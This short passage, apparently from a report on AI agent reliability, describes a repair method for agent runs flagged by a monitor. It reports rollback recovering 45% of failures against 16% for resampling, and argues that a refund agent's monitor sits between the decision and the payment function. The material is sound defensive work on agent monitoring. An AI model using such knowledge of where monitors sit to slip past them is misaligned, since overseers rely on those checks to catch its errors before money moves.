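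Some failures can be repaired during the conversation. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and reran it from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that sampled the run again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. For a refund agent, the repair has to happen before the payment, so the monitor needs to run between the agent's decision and the function that sends the money.
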